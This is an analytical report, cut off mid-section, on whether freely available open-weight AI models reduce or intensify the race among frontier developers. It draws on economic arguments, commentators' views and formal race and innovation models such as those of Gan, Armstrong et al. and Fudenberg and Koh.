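# Whether freely available open AI models lower the stakes of the race to the frontier

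## What open models, commoditization and racing mean

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model turns a question into an answer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, and customers can only send the model queries over the internet. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude work this way. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses "open-source" only for models whose developers also publish the training data and code. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, and Mistral in France, mostly release models that are open-weight but not open-source in this sense.

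The best open-weight models trail the frontier, the most capable models that exist at a given time. The open-weight lag, the time between a capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in an open-weight one, was a matter of months by mid-2026. Companies at the frontier spend billions of dollars to get there first. If a free model does nearly as well a few months later, being first earns them less, and some people conclude that developers then have less reason to race. Others conclude the opposite, because a developer that can charge only while it is ahead has to get ahead again quickly. Both arguments depend on how developers recover the cost of a model.

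### Paying once to train, and again for every answer

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights over an enormous body of data, using thousands of chips, before it brings in any revenue. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, cost around $100 million to train, according to *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department. The agency groups models with books and television shows as information goods, which are expensive to make and cheap to copy.

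A publisher pays nothing when someone rereads a novel, but every answer from a model takes time on expensive chips, a cost known as inference or serving. Technology analyst Ben Thompson illustrates the difference with a made-up company in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* If the company spends $1 million on research, that cost stays the same whether it sells $100,000 or $100 million of answers. If serving takes 50 cents of every dollar of sales, $100 million of sales costs $50 million to serve.

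*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products between August and December 2025, when GPT-5 was its flagship model, and spent about $4 billion on the chip time to serve them. The remaining $2 billion or so was less than half of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's launch. Even the top of the paper's margin range, 45 percent, would leave under $3 billion. These are outside estimates based on press reports, and research spending can't be cleanly assigned to one model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is also closed, had arguably passed GPT-5 within three months, so open models are one of several sources of pressure on a leading model's profits.

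When a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can download them and sell the model's answers without paying for the research that the developer has already paid for. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions within three days because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported that the company still planned to publish the weights by July 27 so that others could host the model.

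Using a model still costs money even when its weights are free, though. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $5 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Thompson adds that K3 reportedly needs many more tokens to do the same job, which could eliminate the savings.

Commoditization happens when a product becomes interchangeable between sellers, so its price falls toward the cost of supplying it. In Thompson's example, three suppliers can each make ten units, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit. Buyers want 25 units at $20. All three charge $20, so the lowest-cost supplier earns $10 a unit, the middle one $5, and the highest-cost one nothing. None of them can raise the price to recover past research costs, because buyers would switch to another supplier. A host that downloaded its model has no such costs to recover,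 but the developer that trained a competing model does.

In economics, a rent is profit above what is needed to keep a supplier in the market. Commoditization destroys the rent from having a better product, but the cheapest supplier in the example still earns one from its low costs. Thompson thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are probably among the cheapest suppliers of frontier-quality answers, so he considers the alarm over Chinese models overblown. He also doubts that tokens are a commodity at all. In his view, the commodity is the finished task, and only when several models can do it.

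### How open release could calm the race

The calming claim runs as follows.

1. A developer publishes the weights of a model close to the frontier.
2. Many hosts sell the same model, and its price falls toward the cost of serving it.
3. Closed developers can charge only for what their model does better, so the leader earns less.
4. With less to win, developers and their investors put less money into the next model or take longer over it.

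Prices may not fall quickly. In July 2026 buyers wanted more frontier answers than the available chips could produce, and Thompson argues that this shortage held prices well above cost. The leader can also lose income even if its customers don't switch. Patience (2026), in *Edition 15*, argues that open-weight models can set the price without winning market share. Buyers can bargain for lower prices if they have a credible free alternative.

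In an early version of the claim, jessicata (2024) guessed in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, posted on LessWrong on May 7, 2024, that open models "if anything, reduce AI race dynamics", and built a small revenue model to support the guess. The best-known version comes from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He complained on X on July 17, 2026 that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on lasting assets such as data centers and chips (post reproduced in full in onusoz, 2026). According to *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026), Ball then said that open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones do but slow the advance of the frontier, because nobody will fund a billion-dollar training run if a free model soon matches the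 result. His employer sells closed models and would gain if governments turned against open ones, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has built open models himself, thinks Ball "is right" and likes the result. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, from July 2026, he writes that strong open models cut closed developers' margins, which leaves the companies less profit to reinvest and leads investors to expect less from them and put less into later funding rounds. In his view, this lengthens the timelines to the most transformative systems and gives society more time to work out the hard problems. He does not expect the effect to be large enough to keep OpenAI and Anthropic from ranking among the most valuable companies. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a 2026 theoretical paper by the economist Li Gan, finds that laboratories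 slow to the pace they would have chosen together if they all publish their findings immediately. Gan notes, however, that real releases come with a lag and that laboratories keep some research private.

The claim that open models lower the stakes of the race has few prominent defenders. Campaigners for open models mostly promise other benefits. An open letter that Microsoft (2026) published in the summer bases its case on spreading AI through every sector and giving Americans control over the technology they use. Brookings says the best American response to strong foreign competition is to innovate faster, which is closer to the opposite claim.

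### How it could do the reverse

The reply accepts the first part of the calming claim and continues differently.

1. Margins fall on every model that an open-weight model has matched.
2. A developer can then charge a premium only for its lead over the free model, and only for as long as the lead lasts.
3. To keep earning, the developer needs a new lead before the old one expires, so its spending on the next model rises.

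Ball gave the plainest account of the middle step in June 2026, three weeks before his post on Kimi, in a piece about government-imposed delays to model releases (quoted in Willison 2026). He wrote that frontier developers recoup a significant fraction of the training cost in the few months after release, before competitors appear and margins shrink, so each week of delay shortens the time they have to do so. The GPT-5 estimates are consistent with this. On the separate question of what a developer should do about a short window, Ball's answer in the July post was that the money stops coming.

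Dubach, in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, reaches the reply's conclusion. He argues that AI companies have to keep releasing stronger and more expensive models because, if they stop, open alternatives will offer the same thing for much less. Tomasz Tunguz, a venture investor, agreed on July 20, 2026. On whether rapid copying by open models will slow innovation, he wrote that "competition tends to do the opposite" (Tunguz 2026). He offers little evidence on the point in dispute. He cites OpenAI halving its serving costs, Moonshot's new model architecture, and an industry "redoubling to catch up" with Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable is a closed model, so the last example shows followers trying to catch up with a closed leader, not a closed leader trying to stay ahead of open models, as the reply claims.

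*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) raises a different objection to Ball's argument. Stout thinks Ball cannot hold both that the frontier stays valuable and that open weights will remove the money to reach it, because free substitutes pose little threat to investment if customers keep paying for frontier capabilities. Stout also expects profit to move elsewhere, as it did with Linux, a free operating system that became the base for Android and much of cloud computing. Cloud computing is a complement of AI models, meaning that demand for it rises when models get cheaper, so a company that sells it may keep paying for models that earn nothing themselves.

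### Where the two arguments part

Both sides agree that open release lowers the leader's income, but they disagree about how that affects the budget for the next model. The revenue model in jessicata's post illustrates this disagreement.

Let f(x) be the value per customer per day of a model that cost x to train. Suppose the best open model cost x, and a single closed developer has a better one that cost y. Customers will pay only for the improvement, f(y) − f(x), so n customers over m days bring in nm(f(y) − f(x)). A better open model lowers that total. But if the developer upgrades to a still better model that cost z, the extra revenue is nm(f(z) − f(y)), which does not depend on x. As long as the open model stays worse than the developer's current one, it does not change the reward for upgrading.

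The result changes if customers expect an open model that will overtake the developer's current one. In an invented example, one customer values the open model at $10 a day, the developer's current model at $14 and its upgrade at $20. The developer can charge the difference in value between its model and the best open one. Over 100 days with no new open model, it earns $400 with its current model and $1,000 with the upgrade, a gain of $600. If an open model worth $16 a day arrives on day 40, the developer earns $160 with its current model, because it can't charge for that model afterward, and $640 with the upgrade, a gain of $480. If the upgrade costs $500, the developer makes it in the first case but not in the second.

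The same numbers show why the reply sounds right to people inside the companies. Before the new open model, 60 percent of the upgraded firm's income depended on upgrading, and afterward 75 percent does. The pressure to stay ahead has risen even though there is less money to be gained by doing so. So the reply's claim that "only a lead can be sold" does not by itself imply more spending.

The model by jessicata assumes a single closed developer, so it leaves out competition between close rivals. Two evenly matched developers already undercut each other and earn little, so either has a lot to gain by pulling ahead. Economists call this the escape-competition effect, in which stronger competition raises research spending. The claim that open models calm the race relies on the opposite, the Schumpeterian effect, in which stronger competition lowers research spending because an innovation earns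 less, or earns for a shorter time.

Lambert's version of the calming claim raises a different problem for the reply, because it is mainly about developers' means to spend, while Ball and jessicata write about their reason to spend. A developer may have good reason to build the next model but lack the cash, if thin margins leave little profit and investors have lowered the company's valuation. A commenter under jessicata's post argued that founders are unusually confident, so the prospect that "it'll be hard to make money" will take a long while to slow their training runs, and that open models will meanwhile push companies to stay ahead. On that view, the reply could be right for some years and the calming claim could be right later.

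### Three things people call racing

Some people use "racing" to mean developers' total spending. The most visible figure, capital spending on data centers, is a poor measure of racing because the same buildings train new models and serve existing ones. Hindustan Times' *Open-weight AI won’t crimp demand for picks and shovels*, from August 2026, suggests that cheap open models could raise demand for chips because people would use AI more. Capital spending could therefore rise after an open release without any developer trying harder to get ahead. Spending on research and training is a better measure, but developers seldom publish it.

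The speed of capability gains does not depend on spending alone. Moonshot says design changes gave K3 about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of its predecessor. If the company's own figure is roughly correct, Moonshot could have progressed faster on the same budget.

Many people who write about AI risk worry that developers will neglect safety. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes a race to the bottom in which development outpaces safeguards and safety investment, and cites the worry in OpenAI's Charter about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". But hurrying and neglecting safety don't always go together. A developer might cut its safety team when margins shrink without speeding up its work, and the laboratories in Gan's model hurry while their safety effort stays the same.

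In this report, racing means spending more on capability, or moving faster, than a developer would if rivals did not threaten to get ahead. A monopolist would also invest in better models, so a rising research budget counts as racing only if the threat from rivals explains part of the rise. The report does not cover neglect of safety.

### The commercial prize and the strategic prize

Open release affects some of the prizes in the AI race differently from others. The commercial prize is the extra profit that goes to the developer with the best model. Real markets also pay something to the runners-up, though formal work often assumes that the winner takes everything. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026), for example, studies decisions to publish models in a winner-takes-all research race. Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, are the best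 current example of the commercial prize. On June 1, Interconnects (2026) described them as the first area where a huge AI market will go on paying a substantial premium for better intelligence. A strong open-weight coding model puts downward pressure on that premium.

The strategic prize is the military, political or research advantage that a state or developer expects from having the most capable AI, regardless of the AI's price. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, an effort to use a model's cybersecurity abilities for defense before such abilities spread, is a small example because its value lay in having them early. *Moonshot's Red Queen* puts the time from Glasswing to the arrival of Kimi K3 at three months and ten days, but that interval alone does not establish that K3 could match Anthropic's model at finding software flaws.

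Open release can shorten a strategic lead, as it shortens a commercial one, but a fall in price doesn't change what a government wants from a strategic lead. Open release may even bring a new government into the race. Another commenter under jessicata's post gave the case of a government that thinks it is too far behind to compete, until an open model brings its researchers near the frontier and it decides that heavy spending on AI is worthwhile. Arguments that open models could calm rivalry between states therefore tend to make an exception for national security. The Fortune commentary *Has the AI race shifted from U.S. vs. China to open* (August 4, 2026) proposes that the United States and China treat civilian AI as a global public good, which could reduce the "arms race narrative", but it assumes that both will continue their national security programs.

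## How the size of the prize sets the pace in race models

Economists and philosophers have built several mathematical models of the AI race. Each represents the value of winning as a number, so one can calculate whether the racers slow down when that value falls, as it might with open release. Only Li Gan's model includes open publication directly, but the others contain quantities that open release would change.

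### Racing by taking fewer precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that a journal published in 2016, presents an early model in which n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

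A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The variable e, called "enmity", is 0 if a team doesn't care who wins and 1 if a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. The prize is e, the difference in value between winning and seeing a rival win. The teams have no budgets and can move faster only by taking fewer precautions, so a faster race means a higher risk of disaster.

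Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. Gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. The probability of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is larger than en.

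The size of the prize and the number of teams enter this formula only as a product, so doubling the number of teams cancels the effect of halving the prize. With μ = 1 and e = 1, for example, two teams run a 50 percent risk of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, the risk is zero with two teams but 60 percent with five.

When every team can see every team's capability, the risk rises, from 50 to 67 percent for the same two teams with e = 1. The leader then sets its safety at Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, because it cuts safety only as much as it must to stay ahead. Open release shortens that lead, which makes the leader less careful, and shrinks the prize, e, which makes the leader more careful. If it halves both, the leader's safety level stays the same.

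Armstrong and colleagues list sharing technologies or discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, along with building trust between nations and merging projects. This supports open release, and it concerns the strategic prize more than the commercial one. But cheaper models alone would not lower a government's enmity.

### What a lab gains by arriving a month sooner

Gan's model, in a preprint dated November 2026, concerns how fast labs move through a "takeoff period" that begins with a model able to automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The safety share is fixed at 5 percent, and each lab picks a constant share for capability research. A larger capability share gets the lab to the end of the period sooner but leaves less time for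 safety knowledge to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them.

Every lab that survives has a business worth B, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a given rival by e^κ, where e is here the mathematical constant, about 2.718. A larger κ makes arriving first matter more. Gan sets κ at 0.075, so a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5. A lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

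Suppose N labs are level and one of them considers taking a month longer.

1. Let V be the cumulative hazard that a month of delay removes when all the labs take it. (A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which is about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe.) Each lab's research produces one Nth of the danger, so a lab that delays alone removes only V/N.
2. The lab receives everything a month later, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate.
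3. Its chance of winning falls by κ(N−1)/N². The prize is Π, and the lab's expected value is Π/N + B. Multiplying the lost chance by the prize and dividing by the expected value gives a proportional loss of κ(N−1)π/N. Here π = Π/(Π + NB), the prize's share of what the whole industry is worth.
4. The lab accepts the month only if V/N is at least r + κ(N−1)π/N. Multiplying through by N gives the condition:

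V ≥ N·r + κ(N−1)π

Gan calls the right-hand side the hurdle. His baseline has three labs, with r at 0.25 percent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, so the prize is worth 3B. The first term is 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 percent, which makes the hurdle about 8.3 percent a month. At that hurdle, the labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months.

If a rule made all the labs choose the same research share, the hurdle would be r alone, 0.25 percent. No lab would lose its place by waiting, and the industry would take into account all the danger its research creates. The labs would take 69 months.

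Most of the hurdle comes from the contest for the prize, partly because of how Gan set up the calculation. He assumed that racing labs put 50 percent of their computing power into research and chose κ to match, rather than measuring it. The 18 months, the three companies and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI forecasts. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe to 25 percent and fits κ again, the hurdle is 1.7 percent, still about seven times what a common rule would require.

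The share of the added risk attributed to the prize also depends on the order in which the changes are made. In the baseline, removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. If the labs are first made to take into account all the danger they create, removing the contest closes only 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent, and it falls to 44 percent in the case with the lower chance of catastrophe. Gan also discloses that Anthropic's Claude helped to derive the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft, and that he checked the output. The numbers are best read as a scenario that shows the direction of each quantity's effect.

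The model also leaves out the revenue labs earn from customers during the race, and each lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever its income. It can therefore test the claim that a smaller prize weakens a lab's reason to race, but not Lambert's version of the calming claim, in which thin margins and wary investors leave labs without the money to race.

### A smaller prize and more racers

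Gan reruns the model with π at 0.25 instead of 0.5 and everything else unchanged. Labs then put 8.4 percent of their computing power into capability research instead of 50 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. But π halves only if the prize loses two-thirds of its value, falling from 3B to B.

Halving κ, which makes the contest half as decisive, has the same effect because κ and π appear in the formula only as a product. Research falls to about 8 percent, and the takeoff period lasts 29 months instead of 18. Open release might also slow the race by lowering κ. Gan interprets a moderate κ as a market in which arriving first helps but customers can still switch to a later model. A free model that matches the leader soon afterward makes switching easier.

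Adding labs, by contrast, speeds up the race. With four or five labs in the baseline, each puts 95 percent of its computing power into research, the most it can after setting aside 5 percent for safety, and the period lasts under 15 months. With each added lab, every lab counts a smaller share of the danger and has one more rival to take the prize from.

Open release could both shrink the prize and add labs to the race. The figures below for a prize of 2B are this report's own calculations using Gan's formula, not his results.

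| Labs | Prize | π | Hurdle (% a month) | Share of computing power for capability research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3B (baseline) | 0.50 | 8.3 | 50% |
| 3 | 2B | 0.40 | 6.8 | about 25% |
| 4 | 2B | 0.33 | 8.5 | over 50% |
| 5 | 2B | 0.29 | 9.8 | over 75% |

If open models cut the prize by a third, from 3B to 2B, and the number of labs stays at three, the hurdle falls to about 6.8 percent. Gan's checks imply that labs facing that hurdle put about a quarter of their computing power into research. Halving the research share delays the end of the period from 18 months to only about 22, because computing power keeps growing and doubling computing power doesn't double the pace of research. So a smaller prize can greatly reduce the share of computing power that goes to research while slowing progress only a little.

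If cheap open models also bring in two more labs, the hurdle rises to about 9.8 percent, above its starting level. Even one more lab raises it slightly above that level, to 8.5 percent. The prize would have to fall by about half, to roughly 1.5B, to offset the effect of two new labs.

This result depends on how much danger a new lab adds. In the baseline, Gan holds the industry's total hazard fixed at any given research share, so five labs create no more danger than three, and each is responsible for less of it. He also calculates the case in which each lab's hazard stays the same when others enter. The hurdle with five labs and a prize of 2B is then about 5.9 percent, below the 6.8 percent for three labs. That assumption seems more natural, since a lab's models don't become safer because another lab has opened. Total risk still rises with the number of labs in the cases he calculates, up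 to five, because more labs could cause a disaster. In that case, open release could increase the total danger even while making each lab less eager.

In the formula, each added lab also has the same computing power and technology as the existing ones. A company or government that uses free weights as the starting point for its own frontier program adds to N, but a startup that adapts them for hospitals does not.

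The formula also depends on what the losing labs keep. Since π is a ratio, the hurdle doesn't change if open models reduce Π and B in the same proportion. But free models may hurt the runners-up more than the leader, because the runners-up sell products closer to the free ones. If the prize falls from 3B to 2B while each lab's ordinary business loses half its value, π rises to 0.57 and the hurdle to about 9.3 percent, so every lab races harder despite being poorer. This is the reply's argument that only a lead can still be sold, and the formula supports it only when B shrinks by a larger proportion than Π.

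Finally, a smaller prize changes how labs respond to each other. Gan shows that when one of N labs slows down a little, its rivals slow down too if Π/B, the ratio of the prize to B, is greater than N(N−2), and speed up if it is smaller. For three labs the threshold is 3, which is also the baseline ratio. With a prize of 2B, rivals would speed up slightly if one lab slowed down slightly. The slowdown raises the rivals' chances of winning, and when the prize is small compared with B, a lab with a better chance has more to gain from going faster.

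### If every lab published at once

Gan's Proposition 3 covers what he calls the ideal form of open source, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. All the labs then share one frontier. A lab that does more research moves every lab forward, so it can't get ahead and the contest term disappears. Its research also brings forward the danger and the benefits for everyone in the same proportion, so the lab weighs all the hazard against its own discounting. The hurdle drops from 8.3 percent to r, 0.25 percent, the same as under a common rule.

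Shared research lengthens the takeoff period more here than a worthless prize would. If speed no longer affected who won but each lab kept its own frontier, the hurdle would be N·r, or 0.75 percent, and the takeoff period would last 55 months. With full publication, it lasts 69 months.

The proposition is about findings, meaning whatever one lab has learned about making models more capable. An open-weight release gives rivals a finished model but not necessarily the findings behind it. The result also requires every lab to publish. If only the trailing labs publish, the leader can use their findings without sharing its own, so it still has a lead to defend.

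Gan names three ways in which real releases fall short of the ideal, one of which is delay. Suppose a lab publishes four months after it makes an advance, a lag similar to that of recent open-weight models. That head start multiplies its odds against each rival by e^0.3, or about 1.35. With three otherwise level labs, its chance of winning rises from 33 to about 40 percent, compared with 55 percent for a year's head start. But in this formula every month of lead multiplies the odds by the same factor, so a short lag limits how far ahead a lab can get without reducing what it gains from each month.

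Private research is another gap, because labs that publish only some of their work have a reason to speed up the part they keep. The remaining gap is foreign competition, which the model leaves out. Published findings reach rivals abroad too, and Gan notes that limiting publication to domestic labs would also require limiting foreign access. The commercial and strategic prizes differ most clearly here. Full publication removes the commercial contest among the labs in the model, but a government that wants a lead over another country would see the publication itself as the problem.

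### When the leader can stop

The labs in the models above choose only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment, from a full stop to a maximum. Safety research advances steadily at a speed g, slower than that maximum. Whenever the more capable firm's capability is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's, where α is larger than β.

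In one race model, firms can follow a strategy called pacing. A firm that is behind always races until it catches up. The firm in front may race for a while, then pauses until its rival or safety research catches up, unless it is already too far beyond what that research supports. When the firms are level, both pause if the danger is small enough to wait out, and both race if they are already far beyond what safety research supports.

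Whether this strategy holds depends on the level of risk. In the simplest case, the risk jumps to a constant λ as soon as capability exceeds safety.

- If λ is below (1−g)(α−β), the firms can't sustain pacing. Either one could race forever and earn more than it would by pacing, whatever its rival did.
- If λ is between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, both outcomes are stable. The firms pace if each expects the other to, and race if each expects the other to race.
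- If λ is above (1−g)α, only pacing is stable, because a leader gains from a brief slowdown even against a rival that never slows.

The prize in this model is the profit that comes with capability, and the effect of open release depends on whether it changes α, what a firm earns from its own progress, or β, how much each rival's progress hurts it. With g = 0.5, α = 2, β = 1 and a risk of 0.9, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so the firms could either race or pace. If open models lower α to 1.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.75 and only pacing is stable, which is the basis for the claim that open models calm the race. If open release instead raises β to 1.5 while α stays at 2, the lower cutoff falls to 0.25 but the upper one stays at 1, so racing is still stable at 0.9.

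Free weights may also help a follower catch up, and once the firms are level, both might pause. Until then, though, the follower races at full speed, and most developers of strong open-weight models are followers. A leader that expects its rival to keep racing after the gap closes has little reason to let it close. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down until the rival catches up and then races again ends up with about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced throughout, a small loss but enough to keep the race going.

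The paper also considers firms that can hide new models internally for a fixed time before deploying them. In the middle range of risk, pacing lasts only if that time is short, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival finds out. An open release doesn't necessarily help, because it reveals a model the developer has decided to release, and firms worry about the models their rivals haven't released. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside the labs, such as the nonprofit METR, could reveal internal progress sooner.

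This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing about rivals increases the danger. The teams in their model choose only once, so they can use that knowledge only to calculate how careless to be. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can react to each other, so each can promise to race if it sees the other racing, which can keep both slow. If that difference explains the conflicting results, the extra visibility from open release would help most when labs are already trying to hold back.

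### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

A smaller prize calms a race only if the racers respond to its size, and several models describe conditions in which they hardly do. *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025) argues that when a technology could cause a disaster but gives the most reckless developer a large advantage, developers stay reckless even if winning matters much less to them than the damage they might suffer. In Gan's formula, making the contest twice as decisive offsets a halving of π. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the size of the catastrophe doesn't deter anyone from deploying early, because the catastrophe would hit every player alike and so cancels out when a player compares deploying now with waiting.

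In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. They find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI if the market is below a critical size, but that above this size firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained in an account published by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". In such a market, open release could shrink the prize until the race had a negative expected value, and firms would still race.

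Their work also adds to the case against more racers. They find that fragmentation, meaning more firms sharing the same total resources, shifts those resources from safety toward speed. Their setup is closer to what would happen if open models let new firms compete with existing ones for the same chips, engineers and investors, whereas in Gan's each new lab brings its own computing power. Their finding also doesn't depend on how much of the danger each new lab adds. The entry result from Gan's formula does, and that is its weak point.

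The same paper also covers part of what Gan's model leaves out by letting each firm's resources vary. More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, so if open models leave closed developers with less to spend, the race should slow down, as Lambert expects. But UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can improve safety, because a firm can then afford to spend on both safety and capability. Taking money away from a handful of leading labs could therefore delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrived.

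## When thinner margins raise or cut research spending

The race models in the last section take the size of the prize as given. In a real market it depends on how hard the sellers compete, and economists have disagreed since the 1940s about how tougher competition affects research. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, trace one side of the debate to Joseph Schumpeter, who wrote in 1943 that competition discourages research because it takes away the innovator's profit. Competition authorities generally believe instead that rivals force established companies to innovate. Much of the disagreement depends on how much more a firm would earn with an improvement than without it.

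### What an improvement replaces

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared what a monopolist and a firm in a competitive industry would gain from an invention that lowers costs. The competitive firm gains more, because the monopolist already earns a profit and the invention only replaces it with a larger one. Economists call this the replacement effect.

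Suppose buyers would take 100 units of a product if it were free, and one unit fewer for every dollar on the price. The old production method costs $60 a unit and a new one costs $50. A monopolist with the old method maximizes its profit by charging $80, selling 20 units and earning $400. With the new method it charges $75, sells 25 units and earns $625, so the invention is worth $225 to it. If every firm can use the old method, the price is $60 and no firm makes a profit. If only one firm then gets the new method, it can charge just under $60, sell 40 units and earn about $400.

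Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that a monopolist that passes up an invention usually risks an entrant getting it instead. In the example, the entrant would charge just under $60 and earn $400, leaving the monopolist with nothing. The monopolist would earn $625 with the invention, so it will outbid the entrant. This is called the efficiency effect. A monopolist earns more than two competing firms earn together, so it loses more from the entrant's arrival than the entrant gains.

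| Situation | Profit with the new method | Profit without it | Most a firm would pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monopolist, no rival in sight | $625 | $400 | $225 |
| Monopolist, entrant ready to take the invention | $625 | $0 | $625 |
| Any firm, old method free to all | $400 | $0 | $400 |

The $400 difference between the first two rows measures racing, since it comes only from the threat of a rival. In the last row, someone has published the old method, which is a simple version of open release. Publication raises the value of the next improvement from $225 to $400 for a monopolist that felt safe, but lowers it from $625 to $400 for one that was already fighting off an entrant, because the monopoly it was defending no longer exists. Frontier AI looks more like the contested case because it has several closed developers within months of each other, although none has a monopoly to defend.

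In jessicata's revenue model, by contrast, an open model worse than the developer's current one leaves the reward for upgrading unchanged. The revenue model has a fixed number of customers, whereas in Arrow's setting a monopolist sells less to keep its price up, so it gains from an improvement on fewer sales.

Gilbert and Newbery's result is fragile, however, because they assume that whoever spends more gets the invention. In *Uncertain innovation and the persistence of monopoly* (Reinganum, 1984), success is a matter of chance, and the established firm wins the patent less than half the time. It has less reason to hurry because it keeps earning its old profit until someone succeeds. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that they had also assumed firms cannot resell patents. If firms can, an entrant that develops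 the technology more efficiently always wins the race.

Research spending also depends on how much a firm's past research helps it win. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* contrasts two kinds of earlier patent-race model. In one, research is certain to produce the invention, and even the smallest head start lets the leader deter its rivals and behave like a monopolist. In the other, past research gives no advantage, so no firm can pull ahead and all of them compete hard until one succeeds. AI probably lies in between, since training runs can disappoint but a lab keeps its experience and its chips from one model to the next. Published weights give rivals part of a lab's accumulated work, which should make it harder for a leader to deter them.

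### What a lead is worth if someone will end it

In the quality ladder, a model that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992, each innovation improves a product by a fixed factor and drives the previous version out of the market. Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman's 1991 version has many products, each climbing its own ladder. Aghion, Akcigit and Howitt (2013), in *What Do We Learn From Schumpeterian Growth Theory?*, give the value of an innovation as:

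V = π / (r + λz)

Here π is the yearly profit, r is the discount rate, z is the number of people doing research, and λ is the yearly rate at which each of them succeeds, so λz is the yearly rate at which a successor to the innovation arrives. If a leader earns 100 a year, the discount rate is 10 percent and successors arrive at a rate of 0.4 a year, the innovation is worth 100/(0.1 + 0.4), or 200. At a rate of 0.9 a year, it is worth 100.

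People in the model can work in production for a wage or do research for a chance at V, and they move between the two until the expected returns are equal. Anything that lowers V therefore moves people from research into production. Thinner margins lower V by reducing the profit π, and faster copying would lower it by ending that profit sooner. This is the Schumpeterian effect, and nothing in the model opposes it. Expected future research also discourages present research, because an innovation is worth less to investors when they expect the next one sooner.

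In the quality-ladder model, the economy can still do more research than would be best for everyone. A new innovator takes over its predecessor's profit and does not count the predecessor's loss as a cost. Economists call this the business-stealing effect, and whether it leads to too much research depends on its size.

The weakness of this model for the AI question is that the leader never does any research. An outsider that succeeds goes from nothing to V, while the leader would only swap one V for a somewhat larger one, so outsiders make every innovation. The reply to the claim that open models calm the race is about leaders hurrying to renew their own lead, which can't happen in this model.

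### Pulling away from an equal

Later models let established firms compete with each other. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000 manuscript, journal version 2001) and *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) both assume that each industry has two firms and that the one behind must catch up before it can take the lead.

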